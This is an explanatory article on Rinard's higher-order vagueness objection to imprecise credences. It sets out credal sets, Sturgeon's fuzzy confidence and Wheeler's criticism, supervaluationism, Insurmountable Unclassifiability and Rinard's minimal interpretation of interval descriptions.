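# Rinard's higher-order vagueness objection to imprecise credences

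## Why represent belief by a range of probabilities, and when does the range have exact ends?

The higher-order vagueness objection to imprecise credences is an argument in epistemology about how best to describe a person's confidence in a proposition. Orthodox Bayesians, who apply the rules of probability to degrees of belief, describe it with one exact number. Many philosophers find a single number too exact and use a range of numbers instead. Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, agrees that a single number is too exact but argues that the range is too, since it has exact ends that real confidence usually lacks. The objection takes its name from the philosophy of vague words such as "tall" and "bald", where attempts to avoid one sharp line tend to produce another.

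### Credences and credal sets

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. A precise credence is a single number from 0, for certainty that the proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. On the orthodox view, one probability function, p, gives all of a person's credences. It assigns 0 to a contradiction, 1 to a proposition that holds in every possible case, and a number from 0 to 1 to every other proposition. If X and Y cannot both be true, then p(X or Y) = p(X) + p(Y). When the person learns a proposition E and nothing more, their new credence in X is the old p(X and E) divided by the old p(E), an update Bayesians call conditionalisation.

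The imprecise view replaces the single function with a set of functions, which Isaac Levi called a credal set and Bas van Fraassen a representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each function is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents you. You have a definite view where all the members agree. For example, if every function gives X more than 0.5, you are more confident than not that X is true. If the numbers the functions give X leave no gaps, they form your interval-valued credence in X. Its lower bound is the highest number that none of these values falls below, and its upper bound is the lowest number that none of them exceeds. The upper bound for X always equals 1 minus the lower bound for not-X.

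In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one marble. Every function in your credal set assigns red a probability of 1/3, while the probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3, as do those for yellow. Within each function, the probabilities of blue and yellow sum to 2/3, so a higher probability for blue means a lower one for yellow. The two intervals don't capture this relationship, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against treating them as a full representation of your belief.

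You update by conditionalising each function in the set separately. Suppose someone looks at the marble and tells you that it is not yellow. A function that gave blue 2/3 still gives red 1/3, but a function that gave blue 0 now gives red 1, and the functions in between give red the values in between. Your credence in red was exactly 1/3 and now runs from 1/3 to 1. If any function had given probability 0 to what you learned, the standard rule would drop it from the set. The ends of all these intervals are exact, and nobody had to choose them, because they come from counting marbles.

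### Why give up the single number?

One reason to represent belief by a range of probabilities is that any exact number seems arbitrary. Mahtani's example, in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, is the proposition that a neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in the kitchen cupboard. If pressed for a credence, you might say 0.352, but you could as easily say 0.353, and it is hard to see what fact about you would make one correct rather than the other.

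Bruno de Finetti's betting method is meant to reveal your exact credence in a proposition. You name a rate p and pay p times some stake for the right to receive the stake if the proposition is true. Your opponent chooses the stake after you name p and may make it negative, which puts you on the other side of the bet. Naming a rate above or below your real credence therefore exposes you to a bad deal. The method would yield 0.5 every time for a coin you know to be fair, but Mahtani argues that for the sardines you would pick a number on a whim, and that it would differ between situations in which your evidence and powers of reasoning were the same.

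So far this could be a point about the limits of human minds. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) distinguishes a psychological claim from a claim about rationality. The first is that in creatures like us there is typically no real difference between a credence of 0.8 and one of 0.8000000000000001. The second is that some evidence makes any precise credence wrong, even for a thinker without our limits. Carr rejects the second claim, but it is the other usual reason for credal sets. In an example of Adam Elga's that illustrates it, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The evidence does not obviously favour 0.44 over 0.78 or 0.21 as your credence that the next object will be toothpaste, and greater intelligence would not seem to help.

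James Joyce makes the point with two coins. You have watched one coin land heads on about half of a hundred tosses, and you know it is fair. The other comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, and you know nothing else about it. An orthodox Bayesian is likely to give heads 0.5 in both cases. Joyce would give it 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other, because the evidence leaves every bias open. Precise Bayesians can answer that the two credences of 0.5 differ in stability, since another toss would hardly change the credence for the fair coin but would change the other a good deal. A single probability function can capture this difference, but the difference does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer a bet on the fair coin to the same bet on the unknown one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out.

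Many people offered bets on Ellsberg's urn would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet against red than against blue. For someone who maximises expected value, the first preference requires p(red) to be greater than p(blue) and the second requires the reverse, so no probability function fits both. A credal set allows both preferences, but a further theory of decision is needed to show that they are rational. In some experiments, the pattern has been less common than its fame suggests.

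### Sturgeon's black boxes

Neither reason settles how exact the ends of the range should be. Scott Sturgeon took up that question in "Reason and the Grain of Belief" (*Noûs*, 2008). In his examples, you draw a ball from a black box, knowing something about the proportion of red balls inside, and he asks how confident you should be that yours is red.

Sturgeon holds that if you know that exactly 85% of the balls are red, you should be exactly 85% confident that a ball drawn at random is red, so a single probability is right in this case. If you know only that the proportion is between exactly 80% and exactly 90%, your confidence should be a range from 0.8 to 0.9, with ends as exact as those in your information. Choosing the midpoint, 0.85, would go beyond what you know, because your information favours 85% no more than 82%.

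Now suppose that *roughly* 80 to 90% of the balls are red. A proportion of 85% clearly fits that description and 40% clearly doesn't, but there is no exact figure at which the description stops applying. Sturgeon holds that this evidence warrants a fuzzy interval, which is confidence that covers a range of the scale but has no exact ends. Finally, you may have only an everyday description, such as "a solid majority of the balls are red". Unlike "roughly 80 to 90%", this description contains no numbers, and the confidence it warrants is a fuzzy region whose ends nobody can place.

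The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes unspecific evidence from vague evidence. Evidence that a coin's bias is definitely somewhere between 2/3 and 1 is unspecific but not vague, while evidence that its bias is about 2/3 is vague but not unspecific. Evidence that exactly 80 to 90% of the balls in a box are red is only unspecific, but evidence that roughly 80 to 90% are red is also vague. An interval with exact ends suits evidence that is only unspecific, which is probably rarer than vague evidence outside of urns and boxes. Even for evidence that is only unspecific, exact ends are open to dispute. Suppose all you know about a draw of marbles is that green has a chance of at least 0.2 and at most 0.4. Rinard denies that your credence in green should have exactly those ends, but adds that the objection does not depend on this, because in most cases no such figures are available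 anyway. Rinard also credits Sturgeon's article with an earlier statement of the worry that the ends of intervals are arbitrary.

Sturgeon thinks even a perfect reasoner who knew only that a solid majority of the balls were red could do no better than fuzzy confidence, because the evidence is inexact and reasoning cannot make it exact. He generalises this into a principle of character matching, on which an attitude must match its evidence in precision: "evidential precision begets attitudinal precision; and evidential imprecision begets attitudinal imprecision." He thinks most everyday evidence is fuzzy, so most everyday confidence should be too.

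### Wheeler's criticism

Wheeler (2014), in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*, argues that the principle is false. His first example does not count against it. A machine dispenses a red ball 70% of the time and an even-numbered ball 60% of the time, and you don't know how the two are related. The probability that a ball is both red and even-numbered could be as low as 0.3 (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) or as high as 0.6, the smaller of the two figures. (Wheeler prints the upper limit as 0.7, but his own formula gives 0.6.) Exact information seems to have led to an inexact attitude, but Wheeler grants that the evidence about this combination is itself a range, so the evidence and the attitude match.

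His counterexample involves outright belief, which Sturgeon's article ties to confidence in the top 5 to 15% of the scale. Claudius has drunk poison from one of two bottles, A or B. Rest is the better treatment for A-poisoning and a stomach pump for B-poisoning. The doctor, Ridgeon, values rest at 1 if the poison was A and 0.1 if it was B, and values pumping at 0 and 0.9. Ridgeon has no idea which bottle it was, so he cannot choose. Then Claudius adds that it was more likely A than B. This evidence is very imprecise, since it allows any probability for A above 0.5, but it settles the choice. Rest has the higher expected value whenever the probability of A is above about 0.444, and at 0.5 its expected value is already 0.55 against 0.45 for pumping. Ridgeon may now fully believe that rest is the best treatment, even though his evidence about the poison falls far short of the top of the scale.

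Wheeler also contrasts two cases of strong evidence. A ticket in a fair thousand-ticket lottery will almost certainly lose, and a careful measurement of a table leg, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, is almost certainly right. People tend to suspend judgement about the ticket but believe the measurement. Wheeler explains the difference by what they stand to gain and lose by acting on each, not by the character of the evidence.

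These cases count against a fixed link between a region of confidence and outright belief. They do less damage to Sturgeon's view of confidence itself, because Ridgeon's confidence that the poison was A ranges over everything above 0.5, just as the evidence does. The belief about treatment is also ambiguous. If "rest is best" means that rest has the higher expected value, then every probability that the evidence allows makes it true, and the evidence for it is not imprecise. If it means that rest will in fact turn out better, it is true only if Claudius drank from A, and a doctor who fully believed that just because it was more likely than not would be believing too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a broader reply, that the argument from evidence to credal sets needs only some evidence to permit imprecise belief, so matching need not hold everywhere.

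### A model for thick confidence

Sturgeon uses "thick confidence" for confidence that covers more than a point, whether or not its ends are exact. In the 2008 article he calls talk of regions of the scale metaphorical and says no formal model of thick confidence works well. He objects that van Fraassen's model, the credal set, is subject to dilation, in which learning something makes a credence spread out.

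For example, suppose a fair coin has been tossed but hidden from you, and your credence that the neighbour has sardines runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Every function in your set treats the coin and the sardines as independent. A friend who has looked at both will tell you whether they "match", meaning heads and sardines or tails and no sardines. A function that gives sardines probability s gives a match probability 0.5s + 0.5(1 − s), which is 0.5 whatever s is. If the friend reports a match, the function's new probability for heads is 0.5s/0.5, which is s. If the friend reports a mismatch, it is 1 − s. Either way, your credence in heads goes from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, and you could have predicted this before the friend spoke.

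Sturgeon (2020) returned to the subject in the book *The Rational Mind*. According to Friedman (2022), in a critical notice of the book titled *Committed neutrality in the rational mind*, Sturgeon keeps his basic picture, in which some confidence is a point, some is thick with sharp ends, and some is thick and vague. He again rejects the standard ways of modelling thick confidence, including credal sets. In his new model, all confidence is a mixture of three "cognitive forces" towards a proposition: attraction, repulsion and neutrality. If their strengths are a, r and n, the confidence ranges from a/(a + r + n) to (a + n)/(a + r + n). Strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give the range from 0.8 to 0.9 that suits the box with exactly 80 to 90% red balls. With no neutral force, the two ends coincide in a precise credence.

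Friedman describes the model as little more than a sketch. It changes what thick confidence consists of, and it gives Sturgeon an account of suspended judgement as confidence that is thick enough. It does not by itself explain fuzzy ends, because exact strengths always yield exact ends under these formulas. A range of "roughly 80 to 90%" would require forces whose proportions are inexact.

### The vocabulary of vagueness

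Philosophers have studied inexact limits mostly in connection with words. Mahtani explains the standard ideas using the word "bald". A person with no hairs is clearly bald, and a person with 500,000 is clearly not. Someone with 5,739 may be a borderline case, neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. States of mind also have borderline cases. Keefe (2026) argues in *Vague beliefs and reasoning* that it is often vague whether a person believes something, even when the thing believed is clear.

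Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek for "heap". A person with no hairs is bald, and adding one hair never seems to make a bald person not bald. Repeating that step 500,000 times implies that a person with 500,000 hairs is bald, which is false. The premises look true and the reasoning looks valid, but either a premise is false or the reasoning is invalid. The original version, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, starts with a heap of ten thousand grains and removes one at a time until a single grain is left.

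Supervaluationism is one of the leading responses to the paradox. Supervaluationists consider the many admissible ways of making a vague word precise. One might set the limit of "bald" at 5,739 hairs and another at 5,738, but none could set it at 500,000. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on all of these ways, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. So it is indeterminate whether a person with 5,739 hairs is bald, but determinately true that the person either is or is not bald, because that holds wherever the limit is set. The paradox fails at the step that adds a hair, since each way of making "bald" precise has a last number of hairs at which a person still counts as bald. But no particular number is determinately the last one, which is how supervaluationists hope to respect the feeling that a single hair cannot matter.

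But the theory sorts people into the determinately bald, the indeterminate and the determinately not bald. If a person with no hairs gains them one by one, then at some exact number the sentence "this person is bald" must first become false on some admissible way of making "bald" precise. That one hair takes the person from clearly bald to borderline. Ordinary use supports a sharp line there no more than it supports one between bald and not bald, since some people are neither clearly borderline nor clearly anything else. This absence of a sharp line between clear and borderline cases is higher-order vagueness. Rinard objects that representing a person's confidence by a credal set imposes a sharp line of this kind.

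## How does Rinard argue that sets of probabilities are still too precise?

Rinard's main example is LUCKY, the proposition that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. You are probably confident that you won't, but no exact number seems to be your credence in LUCKY, as with the neighbour's sardines. Rinard compares LUCKY with a series of coins to show that a credal set does not solve this problem.

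### Measuring confidence with coins

Let B[r] be the proposition that a coin with bias r towards heads will land heads on its next toss. Rinard assumes that your credence in B[r] is exactly r, so you are 0.7 confident that a coin with bias 0.7 will land heads. The coins give you a scale on which to place LUCKY by asking, for each coin, whether you are more confident that it will land heads than that you will find a clover. The predicate MC, short for "more confident", is true of a number r if you are more confident of B[r] than of LUCKY.

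MC seems to be vague in the way "tall" and "bald" are. It clearly applies to 0.9 and clearly does not apply to 0, since a coin with bias 0 never lands heads, whereas you might find a clover. There seem to be borderline cases in between. MC also gives rise to a sorites paradox. Lowering a coin's bias by a billionth never seems to change whether you are more confident of heads than of LUCKY, yet 900 million such steps lead from 0.9 to 0.

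If you had a precise credence in LUCKY, there would be a sharp line between MC and not-MC. For example, if your credence were 0.00006, MC would be true of every number above 0.00006, and false of 0.00006 and every number below it. Rinard denies that there is such a line. If the vagueness of predicates like MC is a source of imprecision in credences, as Rinard suggests, it is natural to use a theory of vagueness to deal with it.

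### Where a credal set draws the line

According to Rinard, Bas van Fraassen and Alan Hájek's interpretation of credal sets is based on supervaluationism. They take the functions in your set to be the admissible ways of making your state of belief precise, so a claim about your beliefs is determinately true if it is true on all of them.

Suppose the functions in your set together give LUCKY every value from 0.00002 to 0.0001, inclusive. Each function gives B[r] the value r, so you can easily test particular numbers.

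| r | Functions that give B[r] a higher value than LUCKY | Is MC true of r? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | All | Determinately true |
| 0.00011 | All | Determinately true |
| 0.0001 | All except those that give LUCKY exactly 0.0001 | Indeterminate |
| 0.00005 | Only those that give LUCKY less than 0.00005 | Indeterminate |
| 0.00002 | None | Determinately false |

A number just above 0.0001, such as 0.000100001, exceeds every value that the functions give LUCKY, so MC is determinately true of it. MC stops being determinately true at exactly 0.0001. (If the functions gave LUCKY every value up to 0.0001 but not 0.0001 itself, MC would be determinately true of 0.0001 too, but the line would be just as sharp.) MC becomes determinately false at a second sharp line, 0.00002, so this credal set requires two sharp lines, while a precise credence requires one.

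In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. MC clearly applies to some numbers and clearly does not apply to others.
2. No exact number divides those to which it applies from those to which it does not.
3. A precise credence in LUCKY would be such a number, so you do not have one.
4. A credal set gives LUCKY a range of values with an exact upper end.
5. MC is determinately true of every number above that end and of no number below it.
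6. No exact number divides the numbers of which MC is determinately true from the rest.
7. So a credal set misdescribes your confidence in LUCKY.

### Arbitrary ends and missing ends

Rinard first asks what the upper end of your credence in LUCKY is. It could be 0.0001, 0.00009 or 0.000121, and any choice seems arbitrary. This objection is weaker than saying there is no upper end, because an end might exist even if nobody could tell where it was, or someone modelling your beliefs might pick a figure for convenience. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) makes the stronger objection about the lowest number that is indeterminately a person's credence in a similar example: "The problem is that there isn't one."

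Steps 4 and 5 support only the charge of arbitrariness. They show that a credal set must have an exact end, and nothing about you seems to favour one figure over its neighbours. The charge that there is no such end rests on step 6, just as the case against precise credences rests on step 2. Rinard defends both steps on the ground that a sharp line seems as wrong for MC as for "tall". Someone who thinks that vague words have exact limits that nobody can discover would reject both steps, but then step 2 would give them no reason to give up precise credences. The argument is a bigger problem for people who adopt credal sets because of step 2, since they need a reason to accept that step and reject step 6.

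### Neither more, less nor equally confident

Rinard finds a non-supervaluationist reading of credal sets in the work of Miriam Schoenfield and Mark Kaplan. On this reading, a comparison is false, not indeterminate, if it holds for some functions in the set but not others.

An example in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality* (Schoenfield 2012) shows why someone might want this. A detective is certain that either Smith or Jones committed a crime, but has no idea which. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 name Smith, who owned the gun and has a criminal record but also has an alibi. Jones has a clean record but no alibi, and left footprints at the scene. A lie detector that is right 71% of the time also points to Jones. Then the detective learns that 69 witnesses named Smith. This seems too little to make the detective more confident that it was Smith than that it was Jones. But if the detective's credence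 in each had been exactly 0.5, any extra evidence against Smith would have done so, just as evidence that a coin is slightly biased toward heads would make you more confident in heads than tails if you had thought the coin fair. Schoenfield infers that no precise credences fit the detective's attitude, which differs from being equally confident in the two.

A credal set can easily represent the detective's case. If the functions give Smith's guilt values from 0.4 to 0.6 and the extra witness raises the range to 0.41 to 0.61, the detective becomes more confident that Smith did it, but some functions still make Jones the likelier culprit. On this reading, you are more confident of one proposition than another only if every function gives it the higher value. When the functions disagree, you are neither more, less, nor equally confident. Rinard compares this to Ruth Chang's view that one thing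 can be neither more, less, nor equally valuable than or to another. On the supervaluationist reading, by contrast, it is determinately true that one of the three comparisons holds, because each function makes one of them true, though it may be indeterminate which one holds.

Rinard grants the Schoenfield–Kaplan reading an advantage. As the bias of the coins falls, you do not pass abruptly from being more confident of heads than of LUCKY to being equally or less confident. In the clover example, none of the three comparisons holds for coins with biases between 0.00002 and 0.0001. But you do pass abruptly from being more confident to not being more confident, since MC is true of every number above 0.0001 and simply false of all the others. The supervaluationist at least moves the sharp line to the border between determinate and indeterminate MC. On the Schoenfield–Kaplan reading, the line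 falls between MC and not-MC, the same kind of line that made a precise credence objectionable. Similarly, classing people of middling height as neither tall nor short still leaves a sharp line between tall and not tall.

The detective's case requires functions that disagree by enough to absorb one more witness, but it does not require their disagreement to have exact ends. Schoenfield also doubts that intervals remove the oddness of exact numbers. If it is strange for a perfectly rational thinker with very little evidence to have a precise credence, it seems about as strange for that thinker to have an interval from 0.2 to 0.3 for one proposition and from 0.4 to 0.5 for another. In Schoenfield's view, the evidence does support precise credences, but people with limited minds should not always have them.

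### Gaps, hierarchies and degrees of truth

Some philosophers, including James Joyce, allow credal sets whose values for a proposition have gaps between them. Suppose your functions give LUCKY values from 0.00002 to 0.00004 and from 0.00008 to 0.0001, but nothing in between. Your credence is no longer an interval, but it still has a least upper bound of 0.0001, because any set of numbers between 0 and 1 has exactly one least upper bound. MC is still determinately true of every number above 0.0001 and of none below it. Rinard concludes that this bound is arbitrary in the same way as an interval's endpoint.

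A more ambitious reply denies that the line is sharp. Some theorists of vagueness hold that there are people on the border between determinately tall and borderline tall, people on the border of that border, and so on without end. Applied to LUCKY, this would mean that some numbers around 0.0001 are borderline cases of determinate MC, so determinate MC does not stop sharply there.

Rinard answers by calling a height absolutely tall if it is clearly tall and not borderline at any level. If every height is either absolutely tall, absolutely not tall or borderline at some level, there must be a sharp cut-off where the absolutely tall heights end. The same holds for MC. Suppose that the borderline cases reach up to 0.0001 at the first level, 0.000105 at the second and 0.0001075 at the third, with each further level adding half as much as the one before. These limits get ever closer to 0.00011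 without reaching it. Every number from 0.00011 upwards is then absolutely MC and no lower number is, so the infinite hierarchy has only moved the sharp line from 0.0001 to 0.00011. Rinard's argument assumes only that every number belongs to one of the three groups, not that each level has an exact limit, which a believer in the hierarchy would deny.

That assumption is open to challenge. In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani follows Rosanna Keefe in describing higher-order vagueness with an endless series of vague languages, where we describe the vagueness of each language in the next. Mahtani sees no obvious problem with such a series, and points out that "super-true", the supervaluationist's term for determinately true, may change its meaning from one language to the next. If so, it is not clear that any language in the series could express "not borderline at any level", which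 Rinard needs to define "absolutely tall". However, Mahtani is defending supervaluationism about the word "credence", not credal sets.

Other theorists replace the division into true, indeterminate and false with degrees of truth, one for each number from 0 to 1. MC might be true of 0.9 to degree 1, of 0.00005 to degree 0.5 and of 0 to degree 0. As r falls from 0.9, the degree must start to drop below 1 at some exact point, however gradual the drop. Rinard denies that there is such a point. In a 2013 article, Rinard makes the same objection to fuzzy sets of functions, in which each function belongs to the set to some exact degree. A function that gives LUCKY 0.00005 might belong fully and one that gives it 0.00012 only slightly, but there would still be an exact limit to the values LUCKY gets from functions that belong to any degree above 0.

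All these proposals draw a sharp line between the numbers of which MC is as true as anything can be and all other numbers. According to Rinard's own principle, Insurmountable Unclassifiability, there is no such line.

### When the evidence supplies the ends

The charge of arbitrariness looks weaker when the evidence contains exact figures, as with the marble whose chance of being green is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Sturgeon would accept those figures as the ends of your credence. Rinard does not, and refers to the 2013 article for the reasons. That article discusses the extreme case where you have no evidence, for which Joyce and others recommend a credence that covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

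In Rinard's main example, Candace is certain that an urn named GREEN holds only green marbles, and knows nothing about the colours in another urn, MYSTERY. She should be more confident of drawing green from GREEN than from MYSTERY, and would surely prefer a gift of $10,000 that depended on drawing green from GREEN. Every function in her credal set must therefore assign a probability below 1 to drawing green from MYSTERY. But her range must exclude more than the end point 1. Suppose a third urn holds a million marbles, all green except one. Her credence in drawing green from this urn should be 0.999999, and she should be more confident of drawing green from it than from MYSTERY. So every function must assign a probability below 0.999999 to drawing green from MYSTERY.

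The widest range can also make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose you know that either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and your credence that all are green covers the range from 0 to 1. You draw a green marble and put it back. A function that gave the all-green hypothesis probability h now gives it h/(0.1 + 0.9h). This raises 0.5 to about 0.91 and 0.01 to about 0.09, but it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and the new values still fill the whole range. Rinard points out that your credence would still run from 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles in a row. Leaving out 0 and 1 would not help, because however many green marbles you drew, some functions would have started close enough to 0 to remain low. With a range from 0.01 to 0.99, two green marbles would raise every value above 0.5.

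Defenders of the widest range might say that your credal set should have a function for every chance that your evidence leaves open. Rinard replies that leaving out the functions that assign 0.3 to green does not rule out a chance of 0.3. You would rule it out by giving credence 0 to the proposition that the chance is 0.3. Joyce himself accepts a case in which your credence should match none of the possible chances. A fair coin decides whether you draw from an urn of blue balls or an urn of red ones, and you do not see how it lands. The chance of blue is now either 0 or 1, but your credence in blue should be exactly 0.5.

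The 2013 article does not discuss a chance between 0.2 and 0.4, but its reasoning extends to that case. The probability a function gives green is the average of the possible chances, weighted by the probability it gives each one. That average can be 0.4 only if the function gives probability 1 to the chance being exactly 0.4, and it can be close to 0.4 only if the function makes chances close to 0.4 very probable. Nothing in your evidence supports such near-certainty. If you exclude functions of this kind, the ends of your credence move inside 0.2 and 0.4, but your evidence doesn't determine how far.

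Sturgeon can reply that his objection to choosing the midpoint of such a range counts equally against choosing any narrower range. Rinard's arguments also assume the supervaluationist reading of credal sets, while Sturgeon rejects credal sets as a model of confidence. But even if he is right about the marbles, LUCKY is different. Your evidence might be that you have found one or two clovers in your life and may cross a lawn tomorrow, and Sturgeon agrees with Rinard that such inexact evidence does not justify a range with exact ends.

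## What does Rinard propose instead, and does it avoid the same problem?

The theories of vagueness that Rinard rejects all draw a sharp line between their highest grade of truth and everything below it. Depending on the theory, the highest grade is determinate truth, truth that is not borderline at any level, or truth to degree 1. Rinard uses the phrase "as true as possible" for all three.

### Insurmountable Unclassifiability

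Rinard concludes that no such line exists. According to Insurmountable Unclassifiability, no set of categories with these two properties correctly covers every number from 0 to 1:

1. One category contains only numbers of which MC is as true as possible.
2. Every other category contains only numbers of which MC is not as true as possible.

The pair "MC" and "not MC" is the simplest set of this kind. The supervaluationist's three categories and the infinitely many degrees of truth are also such sets. Rinard thinks the principle holds for other vague words too, such as "red" (with shades of colour in place of numbers) and "heap" (with numbers of beans).

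Rinard credits Mark Sainsbury with a similar point. In his inaugural lecture *Concepts Without Boundaries* (1990), Sainsbury argues that a single heartbeat cannot take someone from definite childhood to the borderline, just as it cannot take them from childhood to adulthood. Adding more classes, even infinitely many, doesn't help, because one of them must still hold everyone who is a child beyond any shadow of vagueness, and that class will have a sharp edge. As Sainsbury puts it, "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." He instead models vague concepts on the colour spectrum, where we can see distinct bands but no edges between them. He infers that there is no set of red things, because a set has exact membership.

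For Rinard, to say that a number is classifiable as MC just means that MC is true of it. The principle is therefore about belief itself, not people's skill at sorting numbers, so even someone who knew everything about your mind could not complete the classification.

### No edge and no borderline cases

Some numbers are easy to classify. MC is as true as possible of 0.7, 0.8 and 1, and it is not as true as possible of 0. But Rinard argues that dividing all numbers into classifiable and unclassifiable ones would bring back the sharp line. Suppose every number were one or the other. Put the classifiable numbers of which MC is as true as possible in group A and all other numbers in group B. MC can't be as true as possible of an unclassifiable number, or that number would be in group A. So MC is as true as possible of everything in A and of nothing in B, which is the classification that the principle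 forbids.

Rinard therefore holds that not all numbers are classifiable, but also that we cannot sort them all into classifiable and unclassifiable. Nobody could give an example of an unclassifiable number, because MC would have to be neither as true as possible of it nor not as true as possible of it, which is a contradiction. So the view implies that not every number is classifiable and yet no number is unclassifiable, which is impossible in classical logic.

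A supervaluationist might suggest that some numbers are borderline cases of "as true as possible". Rinard replies that this phrase cannot have borderline cases. If MC were only borderline as true as possible of some number, it could have been truer of that number by being determinately as true as possible. It would therefore not be as true as possible of that number, so the case would not be borderline.

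This reply assumes that a borderline case falls short of the top grade. Supervaluationists need not agree, because they think calling a case borderline leaves open which side it is on. When asked whether there must be a limit to the things it is mandatory to call "red", Sainsbury, unlike Rinard, answers that "mandatory" has no boundary either.

Rinard's position is unusual because philosophers normally explain the lack of a sharp line by pointing to borderline cases. *The possibility of vagueness* (Fine 2015) offers a way to separate them. Fine, who used to defend supervaluationism, argues that vagueness belongs to a word's application to a range of cases and not to any single case, just as a set of stepping stones can be uneven although no single stone is.

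### The minimal interpretation

If no classification of the numbers is complete, a description of your confidence in LUCKY has to be partial. Rinard keeps the notation of intervals and sets of functions but gives it a weaker meaning, the minimal interpretation. An interval [c, d] accurately describes your attitude to a proposition H if both of these conditions are as true as possible:

1. You are more confident of H than of any proposition in which your credence is less than c.
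2. You are less confident of H than of any proposition in which your credence is greater than d.

The interval [0, 0.8] accurately describes your attitude to LUCKY if you are less confident of LUCKY than of heads on any coin with a bias above 0.8, which you are. The lower end adds no further condition, because you have no credences below 0. The intervals [0, 0.7] and [0, 0.6] are also accurate, and they are more specific. Similarly, "she lives in Europe" and "she lives in France" can both be true of the same person, but the second is more informative.

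The simpler description, that your level of confidence lies inside the interval, would suggest that it is a point. Rinard's two conditions concern only numbers outside the interval. They leave open how LUCKY compares with the coins inside it, so people who disagree about imprecise credences can all use the notation. If a supervaluationist is right that your credence in LUCKY runs from 0.00002 to 0.0001, that interval and every wider one containing it are accurate. Rinard notes that Peter Walley had discussed related "non-exhaustive" interpretations.

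These descriptions can convey much more than the traditional division into belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. For example, you may believe both A and B, but if [0.95, 0.96] is accurate for A and [0.97, 0.98] for B, then you are also more confident of B.

Roughly, a set of functions is accurate if everything its functions agree on about your beliefs is as true as possible of you. But every function gives LUCKY an exact value. The functions differ on the value, but they all agree that you have a precise credence in LUCKY, which Rinard denies. Rinard therefore sets aside any existential claim (a claim that something of a certain kind exists), and any claim equivalent to it, unless the functions all agree on at least one instance of the existential claim.

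This rule needs some tightening. For a probability function, "you are more confident of B[0.9] than of LUCKY" amounts to "some number below 0.9 is your credence in LUCKY", and the functions may agree on no such number. "Equivalent" must therefore be read narrowly, or the rule would remove the comparisons it is supposed to keep. The rule also keeps the claim that every number is either MC or not MC, because all the functions agree on it and it isn't existential. But Rinard's principle implies that this claim is not true of you, so under the current rule the principle would make every set inaccurate. Rinard could fix this by also removing "either–or" claims when the functions disagree about which half is true, along with generalisations built from them.

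With that repair, most Bayesian methods carry over. For example, evidence E confirms H for you if, in some accurate set, every function gives H a higher probability given E than without it. Under the principle, it may not be settled whether such a set exists, and then it would not be settled whether E confirms H. Likewise, you update rationally if every set that is accurate after you learn E is the result of conditionalising each function in a previously accurate set on E.

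### No best description

[0, 0.6] contains all the information in [0, 0.8] and more, but there is no most specific accurate interval for LUCKY that would make the rest redundant. Suppose there were one, [c, d]. MC would be as true as possible of every number above d but of no number below it, since otherwise a narrower interval would be accurate. So d would be a sharp line of the kind that Insurmountable Unclassifiability rules out.

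Rinard describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and specificity. The division into belief, disbelief and suspended judgement is accurate but unspecific, while precise credences are specific but often inaccurate. If the principle is true, no description of your attitude to LUCKY can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible. Rinard only conjectured that there was such a limit in the 2013 article. The limit does not apply to every proposition. Your credence in B[0.7], for instance, is exactly 0.7, so [0.7, 0.7] is both accurate and as specific as possible. In the abstract of the 2017 paper, Rinard claims only that the combination is "sometimes" impossible.

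The minimal interpretation would not avoid sharp ends without the principle. The accurate intervals for LUCKY that start at 0 have upper ends such as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In standard mathematics, the collection of all these upper ends has a greatest lower bound, d. Every number above d is also above the end of some accurate interval, so MC is as true as possible of that number. That makes [0, d] accurate, and no interval from 0 to a number below d is accurate. d still exists even if you use [0, 0.6] and never mention d. To deny that d exists, Rinard has to deny that the accurate intervals form a collection to which this reasoning applies, much as Sainsbury denies that there is a set of red things.

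### The forced march

One way to challenge this view is to make someone classify the cases one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes a "forced march", in which a speaker has to say whether one grain makes a heap, then whether two do, and so on. Åkerman credits the term to Terry Horgan.

In Rinard's version, a questioner starts with the interval [0, 1] and asks whether it accurately describes the speaker's confidence in LUCKY. The questioner then keeps lowering the upper end by the same tiny amount and repeating the question. With steps of a billionth, the series reaches [0, 0] after a billion steps. The speaker should say "yes" to [0, 1] and not to [0, 0], so it looks as if a sharp line must show up somewhere in between. Rinard replies that this depends on four common stipulations:

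1. If the answer to a question is "yes", the speaker knows that it is.
2. If the speaker knows that the answer is "yes", they say "yes".
3. The speaker never says "yes" without knowing that this is the right answer.
4. There is always a fact of the matter about whether the speaker has said "yes".

Nobody can know something false, so stipulation 1 implies that the answer is "yes" exactly when the speaker knows that it is. By stipulations 2 and 3, that is exactly when the speaker says "yes". Stipulation 4 then implies that for every interval there is a fact of the matter about whether it is accurate. Making all four stipulations therefore assumes that Insurmountable Unclassifiability is false, though Rinard holds that any three of them could be true together.

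Without stipulation 4, the speaker might answer with a series of sounds that gradually change from "yes" to "no", or with a series of cards that run from red to orange, where red means "yes". For some cards, it would then be no more settled whether the card is red than whether the matching interval is accurate.

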